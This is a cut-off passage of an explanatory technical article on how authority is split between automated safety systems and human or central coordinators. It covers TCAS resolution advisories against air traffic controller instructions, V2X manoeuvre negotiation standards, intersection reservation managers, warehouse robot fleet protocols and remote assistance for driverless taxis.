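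The revised text of ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* requires crews to follow a resolution advisory (RA) even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre, and separately prohibits them from manoeuvring in the opposite sense to the RA. The European rule, reproduced in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, imposes the same two obligations. Switzerland's aviation regulator, FOCA, repeats the duty to put the RA first in *Resolution advisories* (2025).

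A crew may decline to follow an RA if following it would endanger the aircraft. Terrain, wind shear and stall warnings all take precedence over TCAS. A crew close to a stall, for example, might lose control by pulling up to climb away from traffic.

The European rule makes no such exception to its ban on manoeuvring opposite to an RA. The difference makes sense because, as in the earlier head-on example, a crew that cannot follow its RA can often still leave the other aircraft room to escape, while manoeuvring the opposite way takes that room away.

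ICAO's revised procedures remain partly ambiguous because they still include a clause stating that nothing in them prevents pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority" to avert a collision. BFU had criticised almost identical wording, arguing that pilots have no better basis for the decision than TCAS can give them. The clause is useful because no rule can list every emergency, but a crew could read it as permission to do what the Tupolev's crew did.

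Seeing the other aircraft is another disputed exception. FAA guidance from 2001 allowed a crew not to respond to an RA if they had definitely identified the aircraft causing it and could be sure of staying clear. A crew that did not respond took responsibility for the outcome. ICAO cautions that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one that triggered the RA, and that appearances can mislead, particularly at night. The pilots at Yaizu also had each other's aircraft in sight.

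An RA takes priority only once it has been issued. A traffic advisory does not displace the controller's clearance, and ICAO forbids crews to manoeuvre on one alone, because the displayed bearing is inaccurate and pilots find it hard to judge another aircraft's climb or descent from the display. Under the present rule, the Tupolev's crew would still have been right to accept the controller's first order, which came before the RA. Their obligation would have changed seven seconds later, when the RA came as the aircraft was starting down. The rule therefore sometimes requires crews to undo a manoeuvre that was correct when they began it.

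### Why the RA comes first

TCAS has fresher information than the controller. It recalculates the encounter every second, whereas the Zurich controller's radar display updated the Boeing's position only every 12 seconds. When the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, it had descended to about 35,600. The last radar update had shown it at 35,900, close enough to its assigned altitude to look level. The BFU later recommended an update interval of no more than eight seconds, which is still longer than that of TCAS.

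Fresher data can still be incomplete. A controller knows where each crew intends to go, can see aircraft whose transponders do not report altitude, and might also know about a third aircraft in the path of the escape. It is hard to say how often that matters, but Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) offer a rough indication in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*. They examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace for EUROCONTROL and found 1,084 encounters in which TCAS issued an RA, none of which involved more than one threatening aircraft at a time.

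A stronger reason is that the two TCAS units have already agreed on directions. A controller who does not know those directions can match them only by luck. At Überlingen, the aircraft were about 50 feet apart in altitude, and TCAS sent the Boeing down only because it was slightly lower. If the Boeing had been slightly higher, the controller's order would have agreed with the RA.

Checking with the controller also uses up the seconds pilots need for the manoeuvre, and the controller may be talking to someone else.

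BFU overstates the case when it adds that an RA occurs only when the controller's separation has failed or is not effective enough. Almost two thirds of the RAs that Michalski and Drozdowski assessed were orders to level off, typically the unnecessary kind described earlier. The controller's plan is often sound in these cases. But obeying the RA disrupts the flight little, because the crew were about to level off anyway, so the rule causes the least disruption when the controller is most likely to be right.

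A rule that always favoured the controller would also give both crews a common answer, and it would have worked at Überlingen, but it depends on the controller noticing the conflict and giving a suitable order. TCAS exists for cases in which this has not happened. A crew cannot tell whether a silent controller has the conflict under control or has not seen it.

Crews cannot decide case by case whether to follow the controller or the resolution advisory (RA), because one crew's independent judgement can defeat the other's compliance. Giving the RA precedence works as a convention between crews, like driving on the same side of the road. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen and the DC-10's crew at Yaizu followed their RAs, as the present rule requires, but this did not protect them because the other crew followed the controller.

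Measured miss distances give the rule some support. Michalski and Drozdowski compared the vertical distances at which aircraft passed each other in close encounters, grouped by the crew's response. With descend RAs, the average was 407 feet when the crew followed the order, 295 feet when the response was too weak and 60 feet when the aircraft was moving the opposite way. The averages for climb RAs were 643, 331 and 268 feet.

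The pattern is what one would expect, but only five cases met the study's conditions: four in which crews followed an order to descend and one in which they followed an order to climb. The study also lacked an estimate of how close the aircraft would have come without TCAS. For one type of level-off order, crews apparently moving the wrong way passed further from the other aircraft, at 872 feet on average against 615. Many of these crews were probably just slow to level off at an altitude that the controller had already kept clear.

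### How authority moves and returns

Crews follow a resolution advisory (RA) first and report it to the controller afterwards. Under the European rule published by the UK CAA, the controller must then not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that they are clear of conflict.

The controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre once the aircraft departs from its clearance to follow a resolution advisory (RA), or once the pilot reports an RA, whichever comes first. The duty to stop issuing instructions begins only when the pilot reports the RA. Until then, the controller may have lost responsibility without knowing it, and can still legitimately issue an instruction that contradicts the RA.

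Once clear of conflict, the crew must tell the controller that they are returning to their clearance. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the aircraft has resumed its clearance. If the old clearance is no longer suitable, the controller can issue a new one while the aircraft is returning, and becomes responsible again once the crew acknowledge it.

This arrangement prevents either side from assuming that the other has taken charge, but it depends on a voice message during the busiest part of the encounter. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the RA. The BFU considers such a delay too long in general, although the crew could not have reported earlier because the radio channel was occupied. When they reported, the Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen was calling on the controller's other frequency. The controller had seen the Tupolev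 start to descend, believed the problem was solved and turned to the Airbus.

An automatic message to controllers, known as RA downlink, could close some of this gap. TCAS can send details of an RA to the ground through the aircraft's transponder, but in 2002 nobody had activated the function for controllers. In 2004, the BFU recommended that ICAO arrange for controllers to receive these messages.

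Automatic resolution advisory (RA) messages also reach the ground with a delay. In the data that Michalski and Drozdowski took from such messages, the ground system processed radar returns every four seconds, and the antenna's rotation could add to the delay. The messages carried no time stamp, so the ground could not tell exactly when an RA had begun. They were still much faster than the voice report at Überlingen, which came after 23 seconds. Climb RAs that lasted at least eight seconds had an average duration of 13 seconds, so a voice report that late would often reach the controller after the RA had ended.

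At Überlingen, a four-second delay would have made the RA visible to the controller three seconds before he repeated the order to descend. That was too late to prevent the first order. It might have prevented the second, which ended the argument in the Tupolev's cockpit, if the controller had been looking at the right screen and had understood the message at once. The message would have been less useful for working out how to keep the aircraft apart. BFU doubts that the controller could have found a reliable solution in the time left, even knowing that both aircraft were descending.

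Displaying RAs to controllers also raises the question of whether they must stop instructing an aircraft when an RA appears on the screen. The European rule requires them to stop when a *pilot reports* an RA, and does not mention displays. Extending the rule to displayed RAs could leave an aircraft without instructions it needed if the message was false or outdated. Without that extension, a controller could see an RA and still be free to contradict it.

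### How often crews comply

The rule protects both aircraft only if crews follow it. The best-known figures on compliance come from EUROCONTROL's study. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of controllers and pilots cited them to warn that crews had followed only 38 percent of RAs correctly and had manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34 percent, though the second figure is misleading.

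Michalski and Drozdowski measured compliance in two ways. The first, Method A, compares an aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment with the speed the RA required. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS orders it to level off. If the crew have slowed the climb to 800 feet per minute after eight seconds, Method A can classify the response as opposite because the aircraft is still climbing.

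The eight-second deadline is also slightly too short for a crew in level flight to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, even if they respond exactly as the designers expected. With the standard reaction time and acceleration, they need 8.1 seconds.

Method B allows for the reaction time and the normal acceleration, and looks at how the vertical speed has changed since the RA. It counts a response as opposite only if the crew have made matters worse. The results are very different:

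| Response | Method A, after 8 s | Method A, after 12 s | Method B, after 8 s | Method B, after 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | not separate | not separate | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Method B is the fairer test of what crews did. Its results suggest that crews rarely manoeuvre against an RA, deliberately or by mistake (about one in a hundred), but often respond too weakly. This fits the earlier estimate that crews fly 40 to 50 percent of RAs incorrectly, though most of those errors are unlike the one at Überlingen, where a crew descended against a climb RA.

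Failures to follow an RA are still dangerous, and they are most common when the order is most urgent. Under Method B, crews followed between 60 and 70 percent of level-off RAs, but only 29 percent of climb RAs and 34 percent of descend RAs after eight seconds. Almost a quarter of crews made no measurable response to a climb or descend RA. Most crews who had not responded after eight seconds still had not after 12, if the RA was still active.

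Compliance with later orders is also worrying, though the numbers are small. By the stricter Method A, crews followed only nine of 29 orders that strengthened or reversed an earlier RA. Because these orders are meant to correct the original plan, weak compliance undermines the correction as well.

The study found poor responses to RAs at high altitude as well as low, which does not support the common belief that crews ignore RAs mainly at low altitude, where they can see the other aircraft. Airline crews generally responded better than crews of business, cargo and military aircraft. The study did not investigate why crews failed to comply, so its figures cannot show how often a controller's order was the reason. Its data are from before July 2020 and cover only the core of Europe.

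The new rule did not fully solve the original problem. In June 2011, a controller's error put an Airbus A319 and a small business jet on conflicting paths over western Switzerland. The business jet's TCAS issued a climb command, but its crew descended when the controller then cleared them to do so. The aircraft passed less than a mile apart at almost the same altitude, and neither crew saw the other. The business jet's pilots were experienced, and their company's procedures required them to follow TCAS commands. Swiss investigators could not explain why they had not.

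The industry has responded with better measurement and with automation. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add indicators based on Method B to its flight data service in 2025, so that airlines could look for weak responses in their own operations. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* recommends the autopilot mode mentioned earlier and a function that reduces unnecessary alerts. Airbus sells both, but the autopilot mode addresses the most common fault directly, since it can start the manoeuvre promptly and hold the required vertical speed. If a controller gives a contrary order while the autopilot is following the RA, the crew have to disconnect it to obey the controller.

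## How connected vehicles negotiate a manoeuvre with each other

TCAS announces which way an aircraft will go, and the other aircraft cannot decline. Road vehicles have time for a longer exchange, because a car that does not get the gap it needs can usually slow down and wait. One car can therefore ask another for room, and the other can refuse without endangering either. Engineers in Europe and the United States are writing standards that would let automated vehicles do this by radio.

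### What vehicles broadcast

A connected vehicle sends most of its messages to every receiver in range. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of cooperative driving, groups the messages into three classes. The first covers the vehicle's own state and any hazards. In Europe, a Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) gives the vehicle's position, speed and heading, and a separate message warns of events such as a broken-down car. The second class covers objects that the sender's sensors have detected, so a car behind a lorry can learn about a cyclist ahead of the lorry. The third covers intentions, meaning the path the vehicle plans to take over the next few seconds and any requests to other vehicles.

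Vehicles send CAMs one to ten times a second, with the rate rising when they move fast or turn. The messages travel directly between vehicles by short-range radio, without a phone mast. The two kinds of radio, ITS-G5 (derived from Wi-Fi) and PC5 (derived from mobile phone networks), are incompatible, but ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, intends its manoeuvre messages to work over either. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) puts the delay over such a link at a few milliseconds, though each vehicle also needs time to process its sensor data and choose a response.

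A vehicle has to judge how far to trust each message it receives. The sender's estimate of its own position may be wrong by enough to put it in the wrong lane, or the message may be out of date or forged. In ETSI's design, software in the receiving vehicle therefore checks each manoeuvre message for consistency, integrity and plausibility before the driving software can use it. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation*, an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives the example of a roadside unit reporting that a pedestrian is approaching a crossing. An automated car may combine that report with its own sensor data when planning how to drive past.

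### Four classes of cooperation

The usual vocabulary for these exchanges comes from J3216, a document by the American engineering body SAE International. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (April 2025), cautions against inferring that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2025) reproduces the scheme from the July 2021 edition, which has four classes, A to D, in order of increasing cooperation.

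Status-sharing (class A) covers present facts, such as a vehicle's speed or the presence of a pedestrian near a crossing, while intent-sharing (class B) covers the sender's plans. In the example from FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation*, an automated car receives a traffic signal's timing and adjusts its speed early, which avoids a sudden emergency manoeuvre.

In agreement-seeking (class C), a vehicle can also propose what another vehicle should do. The two then exchange messages to accept, reject or adjust the plan. According to FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), vehicles may fail to follow an accepted plan, and "all entities must conduct competent operations regardless of others' actions". For example, a car that has been promised a gap must still check that the gap is there.

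Prescriptive cooperation (class D), summed up in the glossary as "I will do as directed", is the only class in which the receiver has to follow the instructions in the message.

### When a prescriptive message binds

FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) explains that an order of this class holds whether or not the road users who receive it want to cooperate. But it applies only in certain situations, and it depends on the parties having understood beforehand that they would obey such orders. So a stranger cannot bind a car just by labelling a message prescriptive. A fleet operator can bind its own vehicles, and a transport authority may have the power to direct any relevant road user. Pedestrians and cars with human drivers cannot take part, because their radio equipment does not control what they do.

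The SAE wording does not list permissible refusals. ETSI discusses refusals in more detail and gives the receiver more freedom. Its example is a police motorcyclist who orders one car to pull in, a second to slow down and leave a gap, and a third to stay in its lane. The motorcyclist needs special permission from the relevant authority, and the messages have to include proof of it. The cars would then have to comply, except in "particular situations" that ETSI leaves to later work to identify. A car that refuses has to give a clear justification, for example that it has detected misbehaviour by the sender.

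ETSI sketches levels of obligation for orders from roadside equipment. Level 0 covers police interceptions and inspections, level 1 covers safety, and further levels cover emergency services, road maintenance and traffic management. A vehicle should probably always carry out a level 0 order, "even if this consists only to stop". At other levels, it could decline a manoeuvre it judged inappropriate, but might have to record its reason for a later inspection.

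ETSI also holds that receiving vehicles are always responsible for accepting or rejecting a manoeuvre. Its prescriptive message creates a strong presumption in favour of the sender, but the onboard safety logic can veto the manoeuvre. The veto is sensible for a car because the sender may not see a motorcycle in the next lane. But the permitted exceptions are still undefined, so an officer cannot know in advance which orders a car will reject. Pilots had a similar problem before 2003, when the rules did not make clear whether another crew would follow its RA.

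### A motorway merge, message by message

In ETSI's design for agreement-seeking, every vehicle broadcasts a reference trajectory, the path it currently plans to follow, which must be free of conflicts. If another vehicle with right of way blocks a better path, the vehicle that wants that path can ask for help by adding a requested trajectory to its broadcast. A vehicle can offer help by broadcasting an alternative trajectory, even before another vehicle asks.

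Each trajectory can carry a cost between −1 and 1. Suppose car M is on a merging lane that is about to end, and car T is beside it on the motorway. M's reference trajectory, in which it brakes at the end of the lane, might have a cost of 0.7, and its requested trajectory a cost of −0.2. For T, continuing might have a cost of −0.1, and slowing to let M in a cost of 0.1. T's software accepts the request if the extra cost is low enough. The two cars cannot add up the costs and pick the lowest total, because each manufacturer calculates them differently.

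In the basic version of ETSI's scheme, a vehicle accepts another's request by changing its reference trajectory. The requesting vehicle could misread this change, since the other vehicle might have slowed for some other reason. An extension lets vehicles explicitly accept or refuse a request, with a number that identifies the trajectory in question.

SAE's counterpart is J3186. Its first edition, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (SAE International, 2023), defines a protocol for vehicles to coordinate manoeuvres directly with each other. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, built a working version for lane changes, following SAE's guidelines. ETSI treats merging from a lane that ends as the same process as changing lanes, so the paper's timings can be used for M and T. In the table's example,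 both cars start at 108 km/h (30 metres per second), and T accepts after 0.3 seconds.

| Seconds | What happens | Distance M has covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | M starts sending a request every 100 ms, identifying both cars and the manoeuvre and giving the intended finish time | 0 m |
| 0.3 | T accepts and starts sending a response every 100 ms | 9 m |
| 0.4 | M confirms; T starts slowing at 2 m/s² | 12 m |
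| 1.4 | T has reached 28 m/s and holds that speed; it has dropped back 1 m | 42 m |
| 5 | Intended finish; T has dropped back about 8 m, and M moves over if the gap is sufficient | 150 m |
| 8 | Both cars abandon the attempt if M has not moved over | 240 m |

T slows only slightly, so the manoeuvre works only if a few extra metres are enough. M must confirm the gap with its own sensors before it moves, even if T has agreed to open it. If a car in the next lane is about to move into the same gap, T has to refuse that car's request. A car without the radio may also drive into the gap.

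Either car can withdraw from the agreement. If M no longer needs the gap, it sends a cancellation every 100 milliseconds until T replies with an ordinary intent message. T must reply within 100 milliseconds of receiving the cancellation, and stops slowing down. T can withdraw just by going back to ordinary intent messages, which M treats as ending the agreement.

### What a lost message costs

At 108 km/h, a car travels 3 metres in the 100 milliseconds between messages. If one message is lost, the gap grows to 200 milliseconds and the car travels 6 metres before the next one arrives.

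M can correct for most of those 6 metres by projecting T's position forward from the last message. The projection has almost no error if T is holding a steady speed, and is only 4 centimetres out if T has been slowing at 2 m/s² for the whole 200 milliseconds. Delay matters much more in an emergency stop. If the car in front brakes hard and the car behind starts braking equally hard 200 milliseconds later, the gap between them is 6 metres shorter once both have stopped.

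During longer silences, the protocol mostly leaves things as they were. If T does not respond within one second, M gives up the request, having travelled 30 metres. If T accepts but M's confirmation never arrives, T does not slow down, and the attempt lapses when the second is up. The wait is longest if M's radio fails after confirmation, because T then stays at the lower speed until the eight-second limit, which sets it back about 14 metres in this example.

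These timings suit a lane change better than a merge. A car that fails to change lanes can stay where it is, but M's lane ends. Suppose M has 300 metres left when it sends its first request. Braking at 3 m/s², the limit that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues use for comfortable driving, it needs 150 metres to stop, so it has to start braking by five seconds, the intended finish time. If it waits eight seconds, it has 60 metres left and needs to brake at 7.5 m/s², which is an emergency stop. A merging car needs an earlier deadline, based on the length of the lane.

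If the vehicles don't reach an agreement, the ordinary traffic rules apply, so M has to give way and T may continue. ETSI adds a rule for conflicts that persist because the vehicles assess the situation differently. For example, M's software might accept less than one second to a possible collision while T's requires more, so only T detects a conflict. Every vehicle involved must then use a fallback, typically slowing down, regardless of which has right of way. This reduces the danger but may not separate the cars. If M and T are side by side and slow at the same rate, they stay side by side until one gives way.

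### Platoons: obeying the leader until the radio fails

In a platoon, several vehicles drive close together, and each follower responds to the leader's braking and acceleration, which it receives by radio. Platooning mixes two of the SAE classes, because a driver or operator agrees to join, but once in the platoon the vehicle does as the leader directs. ETSI's levels of obligation include one for platooning, and its study distinguishes between creating, maintaining and disbanding a platoon.

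The radio allows shorter gaps because a follower does not have to wait for its own sensors to detect that the vehicle ahead is slowing. Suppose two lorries that brake equally hard are travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second), half a second or 12.5 metres apart. If the follower receives the braking command and starts braking 0.1 seconds after the leader, the gap shrinks by 2.5 metres. If it has to rely on radar and starts after 0.6 seconds, it needs 15 metres and hits the leader.

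A follower that loses the signal has to use its own sensors and drop back. Opening the gap to 1.5 seconds, or 37.5 metres, takes about 13 seconds if it slows at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds the lower speed. For the first part of that time, it is too close to rely on radar. Slowing harder opens the gap sooner but gives the lorry behind less time to react. Designers can avoid the problem by always keeping the gap large enough for the sensors alone, but then the radio saves less space.

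The follower's safe state is thus a longer gap, which it needs time and room to reach, so losing the leader's commands is more serious than losing the reply to a merge request. If that reply is lost, T can carry on as before.

### What trials and simulations have found

Field evidence is limited. ETSI describes manoeuvre messages tested in three research projects: PAC V2X in France, IMAGinE in Germany and the European project TransAID. In PAC V2X, roadside units broadcast a list of timed waypoints for each vehicle. Each vehicle decided whether to follow them, and its next Cooperative Awareness Messages (CAMs) showed the result. The project validated its message in several use cases but did not investigate security or misuse. ETSI describes the message formats but does not report how often the manoeuvres worked.

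In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) simulated a five-kilometre, six-lane motorway to test whether sharing intentions helps cars coordinate lane changes. The traffic was 80 percent cars and 20 percent lorries. In one condition, each car assumed that its neighbours would keep their current speed, and in the other it had good information about their planned paths.

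| Vehicles per km per lane | Information about neighbours | Successful lane changes per vehicle per hour | Failed attempts per vehicle per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Current speed only | 4.1 | 3.1 | 57% |
| 15 | Planned paths | 4.4 | 0.7 | 85% |
| 25 | Current speed only | 5.1 | 5.2 | 41% |
| 25 | Planned paths | 6.2 | 1.6 | 79% |

The success rate improved mainly because the cars made fewer requests that would have failed. In the lighter traffic, successful lane changes rose by only 7 percent, while failures fell by 77 percent. Fewer failures are still useful, because every failed attempt makes another car slow down unnecessarily.

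The result is probably optimistic. The simulation used the same driving model to move the vehicles and to calculate the planned paths they shared, so the vehicles received better information than real cars could expect. Negotiations almost never failed, partly because the rules kept separate negotiations at least 500 metres apart. The few failures came mostly from changes in traffic more than 500 metres ahead, which the predictions did not cover.

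The 2026 study by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues tested cancellation on a similar motorway, with 10 to 40 vehicles per kilometre per lane and 20 runs of 200 seconds for each set-up. A car cancelled when it no longer had a reason to change lanes. On average, this halved the time vehicles spent in unsuccessful attempts and freed them to start new ones. Successful lane changes also increased. A car following this simple rule can cancel too soon, because a reason to change lanes may disappear and return within seconds. Both studies focused on completed manoeuvres and lost time, so their results are more informative about traffic flow than about collisions.

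### False messages

A vehicle signs its messages digitally, which lets others check that the sender holds a valid certificate and that nobody has altered the content. A correctly signed message can still be false. A faulty positioning system can produce the same false report as a deliberate attack, and the receiver may be unable to tell which one caused it.

A receiver can detect misbehaviour by checking whether a message contradicts the sender's earlier messages, the map, reports from other vehicles or its own sensors. If a car reports that it is 40 metres ahead in the same lane but the receiver's radar shows an empty road, something is wrong. ETSI wants vehicles to report such cases both to the security system and to their partners in the manoeuvre. Detection is weaker for objects beyond the receiver's sensor range, where warnings from other vehicles are most valuable.

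The harm a false message can do depends on what the receiver does before checking it. A false promise of a gap should do little harm, because M moves only once its sensors have confirmed the gap. A false request can make T slow down needlessly, but in the example above T loses at most about 14 metres. A forged order with a stolen police permission could do much more harm, which is why ETSI asks for the strongest protection in the prescriptive class.

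Vehicles change their identification numbers from time to time to make themselves harder to track, but this security measure can interfere with cooperation. If T changes its number halfway through the merge, M's messages refer to a vehicle that seems to have vanished. ETSI suggests that the vehicles keep the same numbers until the manoeuvre is over.

### What is in service in late 2026

Status-sharing is the furthest along in deployment of the four classes, and ETSI calls it "day 1 functionality". Volkswagen has fitted the necessary radio to its Golf since the launch of the 2019 model. A Council of the EU document from April 2026 describes EU-funded projects that are equipping long stretches of road with compatible roadside systems. Intent-sharing is beginning to enter the standards for ordinary status messages. The second release of the CAM optionally includes the vehicle's planned path,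 about once a second.

Negotiated manoeuvres and prescriptive merging are both still at the research stage. ETSI's specification for negotiated manoeuvres, TS 103 561, was still a draft in the version that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues cited in 2026. For prescriptive merging, SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge directed by roadside infrastructure, with a procedure for proof-of-concept tests in simulation and on test tracks. International regulation is also at an early stage. In November 2025, a United Nations task force on vehicle communication was still collecting governments' views by questionnaire, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ITS/VCTF group status report to WP.29* (2025).

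## Central instructions on the ground: intersections, robot fleets and remote assistance

Two cars can settle a merge between themselves because only one gap is involved. At a large intersection, dozens of cars may need the same few metres of road within a minute, and a coordinator that tracks them all can space them more closely than they could by themselves. Warehouse operators and driverless taxi companies also use coordinators, though for different jobs. All these coordinators can tell a vehicle to go, but only some can end a stop that the vehicle's own safety logic has begun.

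### Booking a path through an intersection

In the mid-2000s Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, designed an intersection that automated cars could cross without traffic lights. Their 2008 paper, *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, describes the design in full.

Each approaching car sends a request to a computer at the intersection, called the manager. The request gives the car's size, performance and planned exit direction, and its expected time and speed of arrival. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path to work out which tiles it would occupy and when. If another car has already reserved one of those tiles for the same time, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, with conditions that the car must meet.

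For example, a car 4.5 metres long travelling at 15 metres per second takes half a second to cross a tile 3 metres wide. Suppose one car has reserved a tile from 10.0 to 10.5 seconds, and a car on the crossing road requests it from 10.3 to 10.8. The manager rejects the request because the times overlap. If the second car slows slightly and requests the tile from 10.6 seconds onwards, the manager can accept, because the first car will have left a tenth of a second earlier. In practice, the manager adds a margin by treating every car as larger than it is.

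A lost message causes a delay rather than a collision. If the confirmation never arrives, the car waits, because no car may enter without a reservation, and the tiles the manager is holding for it go unused. A car that cannot keep to its reservation can cancel it or ask to change it, but the manager cannot take a reservation back.

The tight timing conflicts with ordinary onboard safety logic. A car that braked whenever another vehicle was about to cross its path would brake constantly here, so Dresner and Stone's cars ignore vehicles that their sensors detect inside the intersection. A reservation therefore both permits a car to enter and disables its usual braking for crossing traffic.

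### When a car fails inside the intersection

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a breakdown in this traffic. They stopped one car abruptly at a random point, counted every car that hit a crashed car as crashed too, and ran the simulation for another 60 seconds. Without safety measures, the manager kept granting reservations and cars kept driving into the wreckage. With six lanes in each direction, an average of 91 vehicles crashed, and cars were still colliding when the simulation ended.

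Dresner and Stone then added two measures. Once the manager learns of a crash, it refuses all new requests and broadcasts an emergency signal. A car that receives the signal starts reacting to its own sensors again. If it has not yet entered the intersection, it stays out, even if it has a reservation.

The table gives the average number of vehicles that crashed, including the one that broke down:

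| Safety measures | 3 lanes, all automated | 6 lanes, all automated | 3 lanes, 5% human drivers | 6 lanes, 5% human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| Manager refuses requests; no car receives the signal | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| Manager refuses requests; 60% of cars receive the signal | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
| Manager refuses requests; all cars receive the signal | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

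The runs with human drivers had only a third of the traffic, so they do not show that human drivers make the intersection safer.

Refusing new requests prevents most of the further crashes because it stops cars without reservations from entering the intersection. But it takes about three seconds to have any effect, since cars that already have reservations keep coming. The emergency signal is for those cars. In the six-lane case with only automated cars, the signal reduces the number of further vehicles that crash from 2.23 to 0.77 and halves the sum of the squared impact speeds, which Dresner and Stone use as a rough measure of damage.

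A car that receives the signal inside the intersection brakes only if it detects an imminent collision. Dresner and Stone argue that stopping every car would be less safe, because a car that would otherwise have driven clear would become another obstacle. Standing still is therefore not a safe state in the middle of this intersection, although it is one just outside.

The simulation assumed that the manager learns of a crash immediately, and it covered only one kind of failure. Dresner and Stone still estimated that their system would cut collisions at intersections by more than 80 percent. They relied on a US government report that attributed over 95 percent of accidents to driver error. If automation removed those accidents and each of the rest involved 3.23 vehicles instead of one, the total would fall to about 16 percent of its present level. The estimate assumes that automated drivers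 make no mistakes, but driverless taxis have since made mistakes near school buses.

Later research took up some of the weak points. *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Dresner, Stone and Van Middlesworth, 2009) proposed a version for low to moderate traffic in which cars coordinate directly, without a manager. *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Au, Fok and colleagues, 2012) examined how cars could escape when a mechanical failure sends another car off its reserved path. ASU News' *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues* (2020) reported that engineers at Arizona State University had presented an algorithm for intersections where some vehicles do not behave as the manager expects.

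The driverless taxis now in service use ordinary intersections. When a traffic light fails, Waymo's cars treat the intersection as a four-way stop, a company spokesman told The Spokesman-Review.

### Warehouse robots: the route and the stop

A warehouse may have robots from several manufacturers, and a single program, the fleet manager, usually has to direct all of them. VDA 5050 is a common language for the fleet manager and the robots, published by the VDA, the German car industry association. It standardises the orders sent to the robots and the feedback they return, according to *What is the VDA 5050?* by IFL, the Karlsruhe logistics institute that leads the standard's technical development.

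In version 2.1, published by VDA (2024), the fleet manager sends orders and immediate commands to the robot on two separate channels, and the robot reports its state on a third. These reports matter because the fleet manager's information may be out of date. Suppose it sends a robot a route that starts at the loading dock, but a worker has moved the robot by hand to a charging bay. The robot cannot follow the route from there, so it rejects the order and reports an error. The fleet manager then has to plan a new route from the bay. A robot can also reject an order for a task it is not equipped to do, such as lifting a load when it has no lift.

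This kind of rejection concerns whether the robot can carry out the order. Protecting people is a separate function, covered by ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. A typical truck has a laser scanner that monitors an area in front of it and triggers the brakes directly if a person or object enters that area, regardless of the current order.

The area has to be long enough for the truck to stop within it. A truck moving at 1.5 metres per second that takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 1.6 metres. At 0.5 metres per second it needs less than 0.3 metres. Trucks therefore often switch to a shorter area when they slow down, which lets them pass through narrow places without stopping for the walls.

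The scanner cannot determine whether an obstacle matters. Suppose the corner of a pallet is sticking out into a one-way aisle. The first robot stops in front of it, and three more stop behind that robot. Sending the first robot its order again does nothing, because the pallet is still in the way. The fleet manager can send other robots round by another aisle, but only if it has registered the stop. If it treats the first robot as merely slow, it may send more robots into the queue, and someone then has to move the pallet.

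Two robots can also block each other if they meet head-on in a narrow aisle. Each is an obstacle in the other's scanner area, so both correctly stop, but they will stay stopped without help. A fleet manager can resolve the deadlock without overriding either scanner by ordering one robot to reverse, provided that the way behind it is clear.

VDA (2026) announced version 3.0 of VDA 5050 in April and said it was the first version to account for the main characteristics of freely navigating robots. A robot that follows a fixed line has to wait for someone to move a pallet blocking its path, whereas a freely navigating robot may be able to drive round it. This gives the robot more control over its route, but does not require giving the fleet manager any control over the robot's safety scanner.

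### What a driverless taxi may ask

Driverless taxi companies employ people who help their cars from a distance. In *remote assistance*, the worker gives the car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself, whereas in *remote driving* the worker steers, brakes and accelerates.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes remote assistance as mostly questions and answers. A car that meets an unusual arrangement of traffic cones might send a remote worker a question about which lane they close. The worker can watch and rewind live video from the car and see a three-dimensional model of what it has detected. The worker may then mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, suggest a path by drawing it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car has to make room for a truck in a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars do not normally drive across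 private driveways, but the worker's guidance helps the car make more room than it otherwise would.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote workers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its vehicles act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. The other companies gave broadly similar answers in their letters:

| Company | What a remote worker may do | What the vehicle does with the input |
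|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Acts on it only if it finds a safe way |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve moves outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | Checks it, and may reject, adjust or delay it |
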